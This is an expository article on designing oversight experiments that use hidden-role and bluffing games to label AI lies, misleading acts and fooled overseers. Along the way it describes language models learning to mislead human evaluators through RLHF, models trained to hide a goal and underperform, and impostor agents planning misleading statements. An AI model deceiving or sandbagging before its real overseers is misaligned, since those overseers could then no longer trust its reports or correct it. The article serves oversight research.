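# Using hidden game state to label lies and fooled overseers in oversight experiments

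## Why an oversight experiment needs facts its overseer cannot see

An oversight experiment tests whether a weaker or less informed judge can supervise a stronger or better informed agent. The judge, called the overseer, is a person or model that reads what the agent says, may question it, and must then act on it or reject it. A monitor is an automated overseer that scores text for deception. Researchers run these experiments because AI systems already outdo many of the people who check their work, and nobody knows how well checking will work as the gap widens. Some of these experiments use games of bluff and secret roles, such as poker, Werewolf, Among Us and Diplomacy. Each game has a hidden state, meaning facts that at least one party cannot see, and the experimenter can log all of it.

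A common design is sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and which Bowman, Hyun and colleagues turned into a small experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). The model is more capable than a group of non-experts and less capable than a group of experts. The non-experts supervise it without help from the experts, who only grade the result at the end. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) gives the usual measure of success, which is how far alignment under non-experts falls short of alignment under experts. In the 2022 trial, non-experts answered exam and reading questions with the help of an unreliable chat assistant. Such a trial cannot show whether oversight works if the overseers already know the answers. Bowman and colleagues dropped one of the five participants on each task because that person did far better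 alone than the other four (84% against 57% on the exam questions) and also beat the model.

An overseer may lack skill or information. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer but is worse at such problems than the model that wrote the answer. A poker player facing a bet may be as skilled as the opponent and lack only the knowledge of one card. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) combines the two gaps by pitting models of differing ability against each other as "Guards" and "Houdinis" in four games. One is Mafia, where the villagers are the Guards and do not know which player is working against them.

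### Where the answer key comes from

An experimenter cannot find out whether overseers were deceived by asking them, because deceived overseers don't know it. An overseer who believes a false claim will report that it seemed fine, just as one who rightly accepts a true claim would.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Evaluators with limited time judged a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. In one reading-comprehension condition, approval rose by 6 points while correctness barely changed. Among questions that both versions of the model got wrong, evaluators accepted 41.0% of the answers before training and 65.1% after it. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the finding in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn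 to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They attribute much of it to major bugs in the training set-up, and when they corrected one of the experiments they found no support for the original claims. The blog version of their critique does not dispute the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead. Although the numbers are doubtful, the dispute still shows the need for an answer key, since neither side could have argued its case from approval ratings alone.

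An experimenter can get a key from an expert, from a later outcome, or from facts fixed by construction.

Sandwiching uses expert evaluation, which Bowman and colleagues treat as an upper bound on the quality of supervision, though they relaxed this design in their own trial by using ready-made labels instead. Experts cost money, and a persuasive speaker may fool them too. They are also less suited to studying lies, because an expert can often tell that a statement is false but has no special insight into whether the speaker knew it was.

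Waiting for an outcome avoids that dependence on anyone's judgement, but the answer comes late and partly reflects luck. Bowman and colleagues count it as an advantage of experts that mistakes come to light before they affect the outside world. An outcome can also mislead for as long as the agent behaves well. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *M3-BENCH*, describe a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying a partner who cooperates. One model cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the last, so anyone scoring only its conduct at round nine would have called it trustworthy. But its written reasoning had been drifting towards defection. A judge model scored its self-interest at 34 out of 100 in the opening rounds, 63 in the middle and 94 at the end.

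Facts are fixed by construction when the experimenter settles them before the agent says anything. Elasky and colleagues use logic puzzles with hidden target grids, and an answer is correct only if it matches the grid exactly. They could therefore count how often a judge endorsed a wrong answer, and show that adding a critic cut that rate by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points in the three of five model pairings where debate helped.

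Hidden game state is a key of this last sort. The game software assigned the roles, so its list of roles cannot be mistaken in the way an expert can. The key also exists when a player speaks, and it can include what that player had been shown by then, which is needed to tell a lie from an honest mistake. But it covers only what the game records, so it can be used to check "Ben is a werewolf" but not "Ben sounds nervous".

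### The games

In poker, each player holds private cards and the players bet in turn on who has the best hand. A player facing a bet can call (match it) or fold (give up the hand and any claim to the pot). A bluff is a bet on a weak hand, made to get a player with a better hand to fold. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) divides the state of a poker game into the players' private hands and a public state, which consists of the face-up cards and the bets so far.

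Werewolf and Mafia are the same game under two names. A few players are secretly werewolves and know who the other werewolves are. The rest are villagers, whom *An NLP Interface for Social AI Agents in The Resistance* (West and Fendt, 2025) describes as an uninformed majority. Each night the werewolves pick a victim, and each day everyone talks and votes to remove a suspect. Many versions add a Seer, a villager who can learn one player's allegiance each night. The village wins by removing every werewolf, and the werewolves win once they make up at least half of the remaining players.

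Among Us is a similar video game. Crewmates move around a spaceship doing small tasks while one or more impostors pose as crew and kill out of sight. When somebody finds a body, the players meet, argue and may vote to eject a player. Because the software tracks positions, even a claim like "I was in the engine room" can be checked.

In Avalon, a loyal majority plays against spies who know each other. Players propose and vote on teams for five missions. Any spy on a team can secretly make the mission fail, and the spies win if three missions fail. One loyal player, Merlin, also knows who the spies are. The spies can still win at the end by guessing who Merlin is, so Merlin has to hide this knowledge, which means that concealment doesn't prove a player is a spy.

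In Diplomacy, seven players command the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate, largely in private, then write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once. Promises are not binding, so a player can promise to support a neighbour and order an attack on it in the same turn.

*Confident at the moment of action* (2026) points out that a dealt hand or an assigned role stays fixed and outside the player's control, whereas in other settings the tracked player creates and revises the hidden facts. Players create such facts when they kill someone in Among Us or write an order in Diplomacy. The experimenter needs a timestamped log to capture these, since a list drawn up at the start would miss them.

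### Three views of one round of Werewolf

In a seven-player game, Anna and Ben are werewolves, Carla is the Seer, and Dov, Emil, Farah and Gita are ordinary villagers. During the first night the werewolves kill Dov, and Carla inspects Ben. In the morning everyone learns that Dov is dead. Ben then announces that he is the Seer and has found Emil to be a werewolf. Emil replies that Carla is the werewolf.

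What a player sees depends on their role. The overseer in this example is not a player and reads the public chat. The experimenter sees everything. Privileged access is the experimenter's ability to read the hidden state when the overseer cannot.

| | Ben (werewolf) | Carla (Seer) | Farah (villager) | Overseer | Experimenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chat, votes and deaths | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
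| Names of the werewolves | both | Ben only | neither | neither | both |
| Result of Carla's inspection | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Ben's private reasoning | yes | no | no | no | yes, if logged |
| Pairs who could be the werewolves | 1 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 1 |

The last row assumes that werewolves never kill each other. Six players are alive, so the overseer has fifteen possible pairs of werewolves to consider. Farah can rule out every pair that includes her. Carla knows that Ben is a werewolf and has four candidates left for his partner. West and Fendt describe Avalon in the same way. A five-player game has 60 possible arrangements of roles, only one of which is true, and a "perspective" gives each arrangement a probability.

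Ben and Emil have both said something false. The log shows that Ben misstated his own role and Emil's, and both roles were already in his view. Emil had seen nothing that ruled out Carla, so his accusation is an honest mistake. Farah and the overseer cannot tell the two cases apart. Carla knows that Ben is lying, but if she says so, the overseer only sees two people claiming to be the Seer. A bad vote by Farah does not prove bad reasoning either. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026), which uses a nine-player version of the game, notes that it may be possible to assess such decisions only after the hidden state is revealed.

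Keeping these views apart in software is fairly simple. *SocialGym* (2026) gives every message a public, team or private scope and delivers it only to players entitled to see it, so each player's view is the contents of that player's message buffer. *Verbal Werewolf* (2025) does this with a table of variables, in which only werewolves can see the list of werewolves and only the Seer can see the Seer's findings. For the experimenter's view, *Game Arena* (2026) has each model return its private reasoning and its public action in separate fields, and *WOLF* (2025) logs private scratchpads that the other players never see. This reasoning is useful evidence, but the model wrote it, and nothing guarantees its truth the way the deal guarantees a player's role.

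In the chat-based game of *Four Bridges* (2026), an agent's message may arrive after the game state has changed. To judge what the agent knew, the experimenter has to reconstruct what it could see when it wrote the message.

### Unseen bluffs in Kuhn poker

A small card game shows how much an experimenter loses without privileged access. Harold Kuhn devised it in 1950 as a version of poker simple enough to solve completely. The deck has three cards, J, Q and K, in rising order. Each of two players puts one chip in the pot and receives one card, and the third card stays out of play. The first player either bets one more chip or checks (passes without betting). If the first player bets, the second either folds and loses the pot or calls, which means matching the bet. After a call, the higher card wins all four chips. If the first player checks, the second can also check or bet. If both check,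 the higher card wins the two chips. If the second player bets, the first then calls or folds.

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Kuhn poker has a family of equilibria, which *AlphaExploitem* (2026) indexes by a number α between 0 and 1/3. The first player bets J with probability α, bets K with probability 3α, and never bets Q. At α = 1/3, the first player therefore bets J one time in three and always bets K. Facing a bet, the second player always calls with K, calls with Q one time in three, and folds J, as *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021) also sets out. After a check, the second player always bets K and bets J one time in three; the first player then calls with Q two times in three and folds J. In every equilibrium in this family, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand.

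A first player who bets with J is bluffing, since J can never win a showdown. The opponent holds Q or K with equal chance. K always calls, and Q folds two times in three, so the bluff succeeds with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Over 5,400 hands that match the probabilities exactly, the first player's opening bets come out like this:

| First player's card | Opening bets | Second player folds | Second player calls |
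|---|---|---|---|
| J (bluff) | 600 | 200 | 400 |
| K | 1,800 | 1,500 | 300 |
| Total | 2,400 | 1,700 | 700 |

If a player who wins by a fold leaves the winning card face down, as poker players may, the public record identifies the first player's card in only 700 of these hands. Of those, 400 are bluffs, and all of them lost. Bluffing therefore appears never to work, although it works one time in three. Bluffs also make up 57% of the bets whose card is known (400 of 700), compared with 25% of all bets (600 of 2,400). Bluffing looks like a plain error, because every bluff in the public record loses two chips, whereas checking with J loses one. The true average result of a bluff is 1/3 × (+1) + 2/3 × (−2) = −1, the same as checking.

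Collecting more hands would not help, because the estimate would only settle on the wrong number. Guo (2026), in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*, calls such data "missing not at random" because the action under study affects whether anyone sees the card. In Guo's example the hidden card belongs to the player who folds, but the same result applies here. *Solving Large Extensive-Form Games with Strategy Constraints* (2018) also warns that using only the hands with visible cards gives biased samples. To work around the missing cards, *Bayes' Bluff* (2012) sums over every hand the opponent could have held, and Guo has the program deliberately play some hands to a showdown.

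The exact bias depends on house rules. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) observes that online poker typically shows both hands after a call, while in live play the loser can often discard without showing. Under the live custom, some of the 400 failed bluffs would also go unseen.

In an oversight experiment, the second player takes the role of the overseer. In 200 hands, this player folds Q to a J and gives up a pot that a call would have won, though not through carelessness. Holding Q, the player starts at even odds that the opponent has J. A bet should lower that probability to one in four, because against Q the first player bets 300 times with J and 900 times with K. When the opponent does have J, the bluff has moved a reasonable belief away from the truth. Those 200 folds are the overseer's failures, but in the public record they look the same as the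 1,500 folds to a real K. An experimenter who relied on that record would find no successful deception. A log of the deal identifies all 600 bluffs and shows which of them worked.

Conversation games have the same problem whenever a wrong belief doesn't show in the final result. *MafiaScope* (2026) questions agents about each other's roles during play, keeps the questions and answers out of their game histories, and checks the answers against the roles the software assigned. Its case studies found agents who were confidently wrong about other players' roles, which could not have been seen from wins and losses alone.

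## Deciding what counts as a lie, a misleading act and a mistake

Even with a complete log of a game, an experimenter has to decide which property of a statement a label will record. The label could record that the statement was false, that the speaker believed it was false, that it left a listener with a worse belief, or that it led the listener to a worse decision. Statements so often have some of these properties but not others that two experimenters with the same log could report quite different numbers of lies.

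In *Lying and Deception in Games* (2020), the economist Joel Sobel defines lying, deception and damage separately. Roughly, lying depends on what the speaker believes, deception on what the listener comes to believe, and damage on what the listener then does.

### Three definitions

In Sobel's model, a sender knows the true state of the world, θ, and a receiver does not. The sender chooses a message m, and the receiver forms a belief and makes a decision. In Werewolf, θ could be the pair of players who are werewolves. Some messages have an accepted meaning of the form "θ is in the set Θ₀". For the message "Ben is a werewolf", Θ₀ is the set of all pairs that include Ben.

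Such a message is true if θ is in Θ₀ and a lie if it is not. It is the whole truth only if Θ₀ contains nothing but θ. If Anna and Ben are the werewolves, then "Emil is a werewolf" is a lie, "Ben is a werewolf" is true, and "the werewolves are Anna and Ben" is the whole truth. These labels do not depend on the speaker's motives or the listener's reaction.

The formula works because the sender always knows θ, but players in a hidden-role game often do not. In the round of Werewolf described earlier, Emil sincerely accused Carla, who was the Seer. Taken literally, the formula makes this a lie. But Sobel also defines a lie in words, as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, and suggests judging a less informed sender against what that sender has observed. An experimenter needs this second version, which depends on what the speaker believes when making the statement. A false statement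 that the speaker believes to be true is then an honest mistake. Emil did claim more than he knew, but counting that as a lie too would make most villagers liars, since players of Werewolf commonly state a suspicion as fact.

Ordinary usage gives some support for giving the speaker's belief the most weight in defining a lie. Sobel cites an experiment in which Linda Coleman and Paul Kay gave people eight stories that varied in whether a statement was false, whether the speaker believed it was false, and whether the speaker meant to deceive. The four statements that people most often classed as lies were the four that the speaker believed were false.

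Deception needs a model of the receiver. Write μ(· | m) for the receiver's belief after message m, meaning the probability given to each possible state. Then m is deceptive if the sender could have sent some other message n, after which the receiver would give the true state at least some probability, such that

μ(· | m) = p · μ(· | n) + (1 − p) · ρ

where p is at least 0 and less than 1, and ρ is a belief that gives the true state no probability at all. In words, m produces the belief that n would have produced, diluted with something wholly wrong. When there are only two possible states, this just means that n would have left the receiver more confident of the truth.

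With three or more states, the test is stricter than checking only whether the listener's confidence in the truth fell. Suppose the suspects are Ben, Emil and Gita, Ben is the only werewolf, and he has only two statements to choose from. The first would leave a listener at 40% for Ben, 30% for Emil and 30% for Gita. The second would leave 30%, 60% and 10%. The second statement lowers Ben's probability, but it lowers Gita's by a larger factor, so the listener is better able to tell Ben from Gita, and the formula does not class the statement as deceptive. If it instead left 20%, 65% and 15%, it would qualify, because no suspect's probability would fall by a larger factor than Ben's.

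A message is damaging if, given the true state, another message would have led the receiver to a decision with a higher payoff. If Ben's speech leaves Farah less sure about him but she votes against him anyway, he has deceived her without damaging her. Sobel proves that if a receiver has exactly one right decision in each state and gains nothing from any other, then, responding optimally, she would have done at least as well after the alternative message as after the deceptive one. A vote to name a single werewolf roughly fits this payoff structure.

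### Lies that fail to deceive, and bluffs that are not lies

A lie does not always deceive, because the receiver may expect it. Sobel's examples are inflated sales claims and letters of recommendation, which experienced readers discount. In Werewolf, Ben's claim to be the Seer cannot deceive Carla about his role, because she has inspected him and nothing he says will change her mind. The same claim may well deceive Farah. So an experimenter can label a statement a lie without considering who heard it, but must specify the listener when labeling it deceptive.

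People can deceive just as easily without lying. In *Paltering*, Schauer and Zeckhauser (2009) describe a full lie as combining an intent to deceive, literal falsity and a listener who ends up with a false impression. They treat a lie without the intent as an honest misstatement, and call it a palter if only the literal falsity is missing. Zeckhauser, a tournament bridge player, gives the example of telling people that he reached the finals of a world championship without mentioning that a tenth of the pairs did. They suspect that palters do more total harm than lies, because palters are harder to detect and people rarely punish them.

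Kuhn poker supplies a case with exact numbers. Take the equilibrium used earlier, in which the first player bets J one time in three, always bets K and never bets Q. A second player holding Q starts at 1/2 that the opponent has J. After a bet, Bayes' rule gives

P(J | check) = (1/2 × 2/3) / (1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1) = 2/5.

The same move therefore affects the two holders in opposite ways:

| Second player's card | Probability of J at the start | After a bet | After a check |
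|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| K | 1/2 | 1 | 2/5 |

When the first player bets with J, a receiver who holds Q and reasons perfectly assigns probability 1/4 to the truth. A check would have made that receiver certain of the truth. In Sobel's formula, p is 1/4 and ρ puts all its probability on K. The bet therefore deceives a receiver holding Q, although nobody has said anything false. A receiver holding K can tell that the bet is a bluff, because the first player never bets with Q.

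This holds across the family of equilibria that *AlphaExploitem* lists. The first player bets K three times as often as J, so after a bet the holder of Q always gives J a probability of 1/4. After a check, that probability is (1 − α)/(2 − 4α), which is never below 1/2. For α below 1/3, the first player also sometimes checks with K, which *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* calls a trap. At α = 1/6, a holder of Q gives K a probability of 3/8 after a check and 3/4 after a bet, so the check is deceptive when the card is K. An experimenter who counts only bluffs with weak hands would miss these deceptive checks.

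The definitions can be extended to bets by treating a bet as a message, but some carry over better than others. Sobel calls a poker bet an "indirect statement about the quality of one's hand". It has no accepted meaning, so it cannot be a lie. The test for deception still applies, because it uses only beliefs. Damage is harder to assess, because a bet also changes the size of the pot, whereas a message in Sobel's basic model affects the receiver's payoff only by changing the receiver's decision. Suppose a player holds Q and the opponent holds J. If the opponent checks, the player wins one chip. If the opponent bluffs, the player calls one time in three and wins two chips, and otherwise folds and loses one, for an average of zero. The player ends up one chip worse off than after a check, but the mistaken belief costs two chips, because a player who knew about the J would always call and win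 two. The larger pot offsets one of those two chips.

### Compared with what?

Sobel judges whether a message is deceptive by comparing it with any other message the sender could have sent, which causes problems in hidden-role games. A werewolf can nearly always confess. If listeners would believe the confession, every statement that leaves them with any doubt about the werewolf's role counts as deceptive, so the label mostly records who the werewolves are. The label also applies to an honest villager who defends herself clumsily when a better defence was available.

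An alternative test for deception compares the receiver's beliefs before and after the message. Sobel points out that this test can class a message as deceptive even though the receiver would have reached the same belief whatever the sender said, and that in some situations it would class every available message as deceptive.

Requiring both comparisons deals with these faults. A misleading act is then a statement or move, true or false, that shifts the receiver's belief away from the truth when another available one would not have. The bluff against Q still qualifies, since it moves the belief from 1/2 to 1/4 and a check would have moved it to 1. A werewolf's small talk does not qualify if it changes nobody's belief. The villager whose own words make others suspect her does qualify, so an experimenter should not take the label to mean that a player intended to deceive.

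Some definitions of deception require more than an effect on belief. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), an agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes the proposition, and S does not believe it. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts the same conditions and notes that true statements and strategic omissions can meet them. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) does not require intention. It counts signals that give the receiver false beliefs and lead to actions that benefit the system. Both definitions are hard to apply to the Kuhn bluff, because it is unclear whether a player who assigns a probability of 3/4 to the opponent holding K "believes" it. Sobel's comparison of probabilities avoids that question. Requiring intention adds another difficulty, because a log of the game often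 does not show what an agent intended.

### Knowing falsehoods

Effects on listeners do not matter to an experimenter who wants to train or test a lie detector. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (*Telling FIBS*, 2026) built a large data set for training probes, which are classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They label only knowing falsehoods, because deception typically involves intent and they wanted to avoid the philosophical uncertainty around it. A response contains a knowing falsehood if it asserts at least one statement that the model believes to be false, given everything that came before the response. Misleading but true statements do not count.

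The older philosophical definition of a lie is narrower. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), it also requires an addressee whom the speaker intends to convince, so a speaker cannot lie to an eavesdropper. If two criminals who know that the FBI is listening discuss a fake pick-up, they have not lied to the FBI. An overseer who silently reads a Werewolf chat is in much the same position, since two werewolves could stage a quarrel to mislead the overseer without lying to the overseer. That seems a good reason to drop the addressee condition in an oversight experiment.

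The difficulty is showing what a model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three grounds:

- **Evidence in the context.** The text in front of the model clearly establishes a fact, for instance through the result of a tool it has used.
- **Neutral elicitation.** The context contains some pressure that should push the model towards denying the fact. With that pressure removed and as little else changed as possible, the model asserts the fact with high probability.
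- **Belief instilled by training.** The model does well on training data that it could not have handled without taking the fact to be true.

In one test of neutral elicitation, they kept an exam question only if a model gave the same answer ten times out of ten, then added a hint that pushed the model towards another answer. For the third ground, they used models trained to have a hidden goal and deny it. This ground is less secure than it sounds, because their investigation suggested that one such model, which was supposed to underperform on mathematics, did not necessarily believe it had that goal when asked.

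Game state supplies the first ground for attributing a belief to a model, which is the information in its prompt. A werewolf's prompt states its role, and an Among Us player's prompt may list every room it has entered. A model can learn the rules of the game in training, but not the roles that the software assigned at random a minute ago. Neutral elicitation requires extra runs of the model, which no game log contains.

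Even the first ground depends on what the speaker could see, because a fact in the experimenter's log doesn't show that a player lied if the player never saw it. When Emil accused Carla, her role was in the log but not in his context.

### Five awkward cases

Suppose that Red is an impostor in Among Us. Red visited Medbay, walked to Electrical and killed Blue there.

At the meeting, Red says, "I was in Medbay earlier." This is true, so it is not a lie under any of the definitions above. Whether it misleads depends on how often impostors and crewmates each offer this kind of alibi. Suppose a listener initially thinks there is a one in three chance that Red is an impostor. That probability should fall to one in five if impostors offer such alibis half as often as crewmates do, and stay the same if both offer them equally often. The label also depends on the time the claim refers to, because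 "In Medbay" would be a lie if Red were answering "Where were you when Blue died?"

Suppose Green, a crewmate, says she was in Admin when she was in Storage. A human player may have forgotten. If Green is a language model with its own movements listed in its prompt, that list implies that it knew better, and the statement is labeled a knowing falsehood. Hollinsworth and colleagues' instructions for checking labels treat a claimed location as untruthful if the record of moves rules it out, which could cause a misreading to be labeled a lie. To test for this, researchers could show the model the same record with no game to win and ask where Green was. If it still answers "Admin", it probably misread the record.

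Red then says that Yellow was in Electrical too. Red believes this is false, having last seen Yellow heading for Navigation, but Yellow had doubled back and was there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar case from Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which a prisoner lies by making up a hiding place for his comrade and happens to name the right one. Hollinsworth and colleagues likewise allow that a statement can count as a knowing falsehood even if it is true. A program that compares statements only with the real positions would mark Red as honest. Whether Red deceived the listeners depends on the fact in question, because they move towards the truth about where Yellow was and possibly away from it about who killed Blue. The experimenter has to choose in advance which fact to judge their beliefs on.

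Silence asserts nothing unless it has an agreed meaning, so it is not normally a lie. A California court found a prospective juror guilty of perjury after treating his failure to raise his hand as a negative answer. Players in a game can create the same convention by agreeing that anyone who was in Electrical must speak up. Silence can also carry information without any agreement, much as a player holding Q in Kuhn poker can infer from a check that the opponent has J.

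Vague remarks are the hardest to label consistently. In the *Telling FIBS* data, an impostor that had just killed a player wrote privately that it would make a misleading statement, then publicly suggested that everyone discuss who had been in which room. The label is "no falsehood", because the suggestion asserts nothing false. "I'm not sure who did it" sounds just as vague, but when the killer says it, it is a false claim about the killer's own mind and is untruthful under the checking instructions. "It's probably Yellow" is less clear-cut. Sobel is unsure whether to call a statement of probability a lie, since an observer may have no proof of what probability the speaker had in mind. The case is easier when the speaker is an impostor who knows that Yellow is innocent, because the role list shows that the honest probability was zero.

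The table below applies the definitions to these cases. The "False in the log" column compares the statement with the true state, as Sobel's formula does when read literally. The "Deceptive" column uses Sobel's comparison with any available message, on the assumption that listeners would believe a confession or a correction. The hedge is the suggestion to discuss rooms. No row has the same answer in every column, so knowing falsehoods and misleading acts are worth storing as separate labels.

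| Case | False in the log | Traditional lie | Knowing falsehood | Deceptive | Misleading act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impostor's true alibi | no | no | no | yes | if it lowers suspicion of Red |
| Crewmate's misremembered room | yes | no | yes if the moves are in the speaker's context; otherwise no | yes, if listeners believe it | yes, if listeners believe it |
| True statement the speaker thinks false | no | yes | yes | not about Yellow's location | not about Yellow's location |
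| Silence, with no agreed meaning | no | no | no | yes | if it lowers suspicion of Red |
| Vague hedge | no | no | no | yes | if it lowers suspicion of the speaker |

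## Choosing the game and controlling who sees what

The game largely determines which of these labels an experimenter can assign with confidence. Players have to make many claims about facts that the software records.

| Hidden fact | Example | Who sets it | What the log settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards played face down | Bluff | the deal, then the player | whether the announced rank was true | whether the player expected anyone to believe it |
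| Private cards behind a bet | poker | the deal | how strong the hand was | what the bet led others to believe |
| Secret roles | Werewolf, Avalon | the software, at the start | claims about roles the speaker knows | suspicions and guesses |
| Movements and kills | Among Us | the players, step by step | who was where, and when | what a witness noticed |
| Planned moves | Diplomacy | the players, until they submit orders | whether the order matched the promise | whether the plan changed in between |

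Claims about cards give the cleanest labels. In Bluff, also called Cheat, players take turns putting cards face down and announcing their rank, and anyone may challenge the announcement. Players choose the cards from their own hands, so a false announcement is a lie unless the player misread a card. Under common rules, a player who lacks the required rank has to lie. The experimenter should therefore log the whole hand to separate forced lies from chosen ones.

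The experimenter knows the player's card but can't tell from the card alone whether a bet is misleading. Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker bets every J and every K. An opponent who holds Q and knows this strategy still thinks J and K are equally likely after a bet, so a bet with J hasn't changed that opponent's belief. In the equilibrium used earlier, the same bet lowers the opponent's probability of J from 1/2 to 1/4. To label a bet misleading, the experimenter needs the player's whole strategy, either estimated over many hands or fixed in advance.

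Small invented games make this easier. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to generate new two-player betting games, and reports exact equilibria for 27 games. A model can't recite a memorised solution to a new game, as it might for Kuhn poker, but it can still use what it knows about bluffing. Many of the generated games were unsuitable, so the researchers kept only 2,000 of 12,351. They rejected, for example, any game in which one seat won more than 65% of the decided deals under random play.

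Among Us produces many checkable claims because players have to account for where they were. *QUACK* (2026) describes a similar game for models that process images as well as text. The researchers can use its logs to reconstruct each agent's path tick by tick and check every statement in the discussion against it. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the game's short meetings, clear roles and observable moves make it possible to match speech with outcomes in one data set. In the three-dimensional version of Among Us in *Lies We Can See* (2026), agents can also deceive by their actions, so the logs need to record more than messages. For example, an impostor can stand at a console and pretend to work without saying anything.

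For training or testing a lie detector, claims about cards or movements seem the best choice, since both give many statements that the speaker knew to be true or false. A solved betting game is better for studying misleading acts. Werewolf gives an overseer more realistic conversation to judge, but fewer statements that anyone can label. Diplomacy is worth the extra difficulty mainly when the experiment is about broken promises.

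### Facts that players create and change

The hidden fact in *Confident at the moment of action* can change during play, unlike a dealt card or an assigned role. The study uses Regent Chess, a chess variant in which each side has one royal piece and wins by capturing the other side's. The king is royal at first. From the fourth turn, a player may secretly make another piece royal without using up the turn, and may do so again after 15 more moves. The software logs every switch, so the experimenter can replay a finished game and find each side's royal piece at any move.

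A label for a statement about such a fact has to use the fact's value when the statement is made. If the players could talk, "my king is still royal" might be true on move 10 and false on move 11. The hidden fact is also harder to hold constant. Shadarevian and colleagues can give two models the same deal and have them swap seats, but a player who chooses where to hide the royal piece may choose differently next time. An overseer might also learn a player's favourite hiding places and do well without noticing any deception.

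In the experiment, language models played against a simple program. Each turn, the model returned a move and its probabilities for where the program's royal piece was. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had given at least a 50% chance of being royal, and one of them was royal. It could still win when its probabilities were wrong. In one game, it put 70% and 20% on two squares and nothing on a third, captured the piece on the third square for ordinary tactical reasons, and won because that piece was royal.

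Even a hand-built tracker with full access to the game's internal state did not reliably beat uniform guessing once the rules no longer determined the answer, so the model's errors don't show that it missed clues a better player would have caught. After a switch, a predictor using public features of the position had the piece that had become royal among its top three guesses 83.1% of the time, against 37.5% for a naive baseline. But the program switched at close to random times, so a predictor could rarely tell whether a switch had happened. The model's fault was that it was too confident. Anyone designing an oversight experiment should likewise check that the overseer gets usable evidence, because without it even an overseer with good judgement will fail.

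The opposite problem arises at the start of a game, when the rules guarantee that the king is still royal. The study leaves those early moves out of its comparisons of belief quality, because a player who has read the rules doesn't need to infer which piece is royal.

The study shows that an experimenter who creates a fact can log it exactly. It provides less evidence about how models hide facts, because the models were tracking a secret held by a scripted program, and the two sides never exchanged messages.

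### What to log

The log needs four kinds of entry, all on one clock:

1. The world state. Record every role, card, position and order, with a new entry whenever one changes.
2. Each player's observations. Record what the game let each player see at each step, separately for each player.
3. Messages. Record the sender, the exact text, the players entitled to read it, and whether it reached them.
4. Times. Record when each event happened, when each player learned of it, and when the software assembled the prompt from which a model wrote its statement.

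Many games already store the world state, since the software cannot run without it. The world state is not enough on its own because, as with Emil's accusation of Carla, it only shows whether a statement was true. Suppose Yellow is in Electrical at step 14, and at a later meeting Green says, "Yellow was nowhere near Electrical." The statement is false in all three of the following cases.

| What happened to Green | In Green's observations | In Green's prompt at the meeting | Label |
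|---|---|---|---|
| Saw Yellow in Electrical | yes | yes | knowing falsehood |
| Saw Yellow there, but the software later cut old entries to save space | yes | no | honest mistake, if Green believed it |
| Never had Yellow in view | no | no | honest mistake, if Green believed it |

The full text of the prompt for each statement is the safest record of what the model could see when it made that statement. Working out the observations afterwards from everyone's positions and the rules of sight may be enough in a simple game, but it fails in the middle case, where the game showed Green the fact but the model no longer had it when it spoke.

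What a player observes can also differ from what happened. In the Among Us data that Hollinsworth and colleagues used, the summary given to one impostor lists another player as "Seemingly doing task". The world state should record whether the task was real, and the observation should record how it looked. An experimenter who merges the two might credit a witness with knowledge the witness didn't have.

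The log should also keep the model's raw reply alongside the resulting move. When Shadarevian and colleagues could not parse a reply, their software substituted a random legal action. This affected at most 0.33% of moves, but a random bet on a weak hand looks exactly like a bluff. The experimenter should flag substituted moves and leave them unlabelled.

### A worked design for Werewolf

The framework in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* is a good model for the whole arrangement. It runs Werewolf with nine players: three werewolves, three villagers, a Seer, a Witch who may save a victim or poison a player, and a Hunter who may shoot someone on dying. Only the game engine, the program that applies the rules, holds the true roles. Before each decision, a separate component builds the context for player i at time t:

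context(i, t) = f(public history, i's private history, public status of players, i's legal actions)

The private history differs by role. The Witch's, for example, includes whom the werewolves have attacked. The software converts all this to plain text before passing it to the model, so the agent has no link to the engine that it could use to look up a role. This is much safer than giving every agent the full state and telling it to ignore what it shouldn't know.

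One program then extracts the intended action from the model's reply, another removes material that does not belong in the game, and a third tests whether the action is legal. If any of these steps fails, the software substitutes a safe legal action where it can and records the substitution. This happened in 28 of 11,724 decisions in one set of 200 games. The engine then applies the action and logs the result. An evaluator reads the true roles only after the game ends.

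This late reading lets the researchers grade decisions without helping the players. They checked every use of the Witch's poison against the role list. In 200 games, the Witch used poison 29 times, 22 of them on someone on the village's side. In 200 other games, each agent also received a summary of how likely each player was to hold each role, computed only from what that agent could see. In those games, the Witch poisoned 11 players, 4 of them on the village's side. The numbers are small, but the counting method is sound, and a separate log of the poison targets matched the counts.

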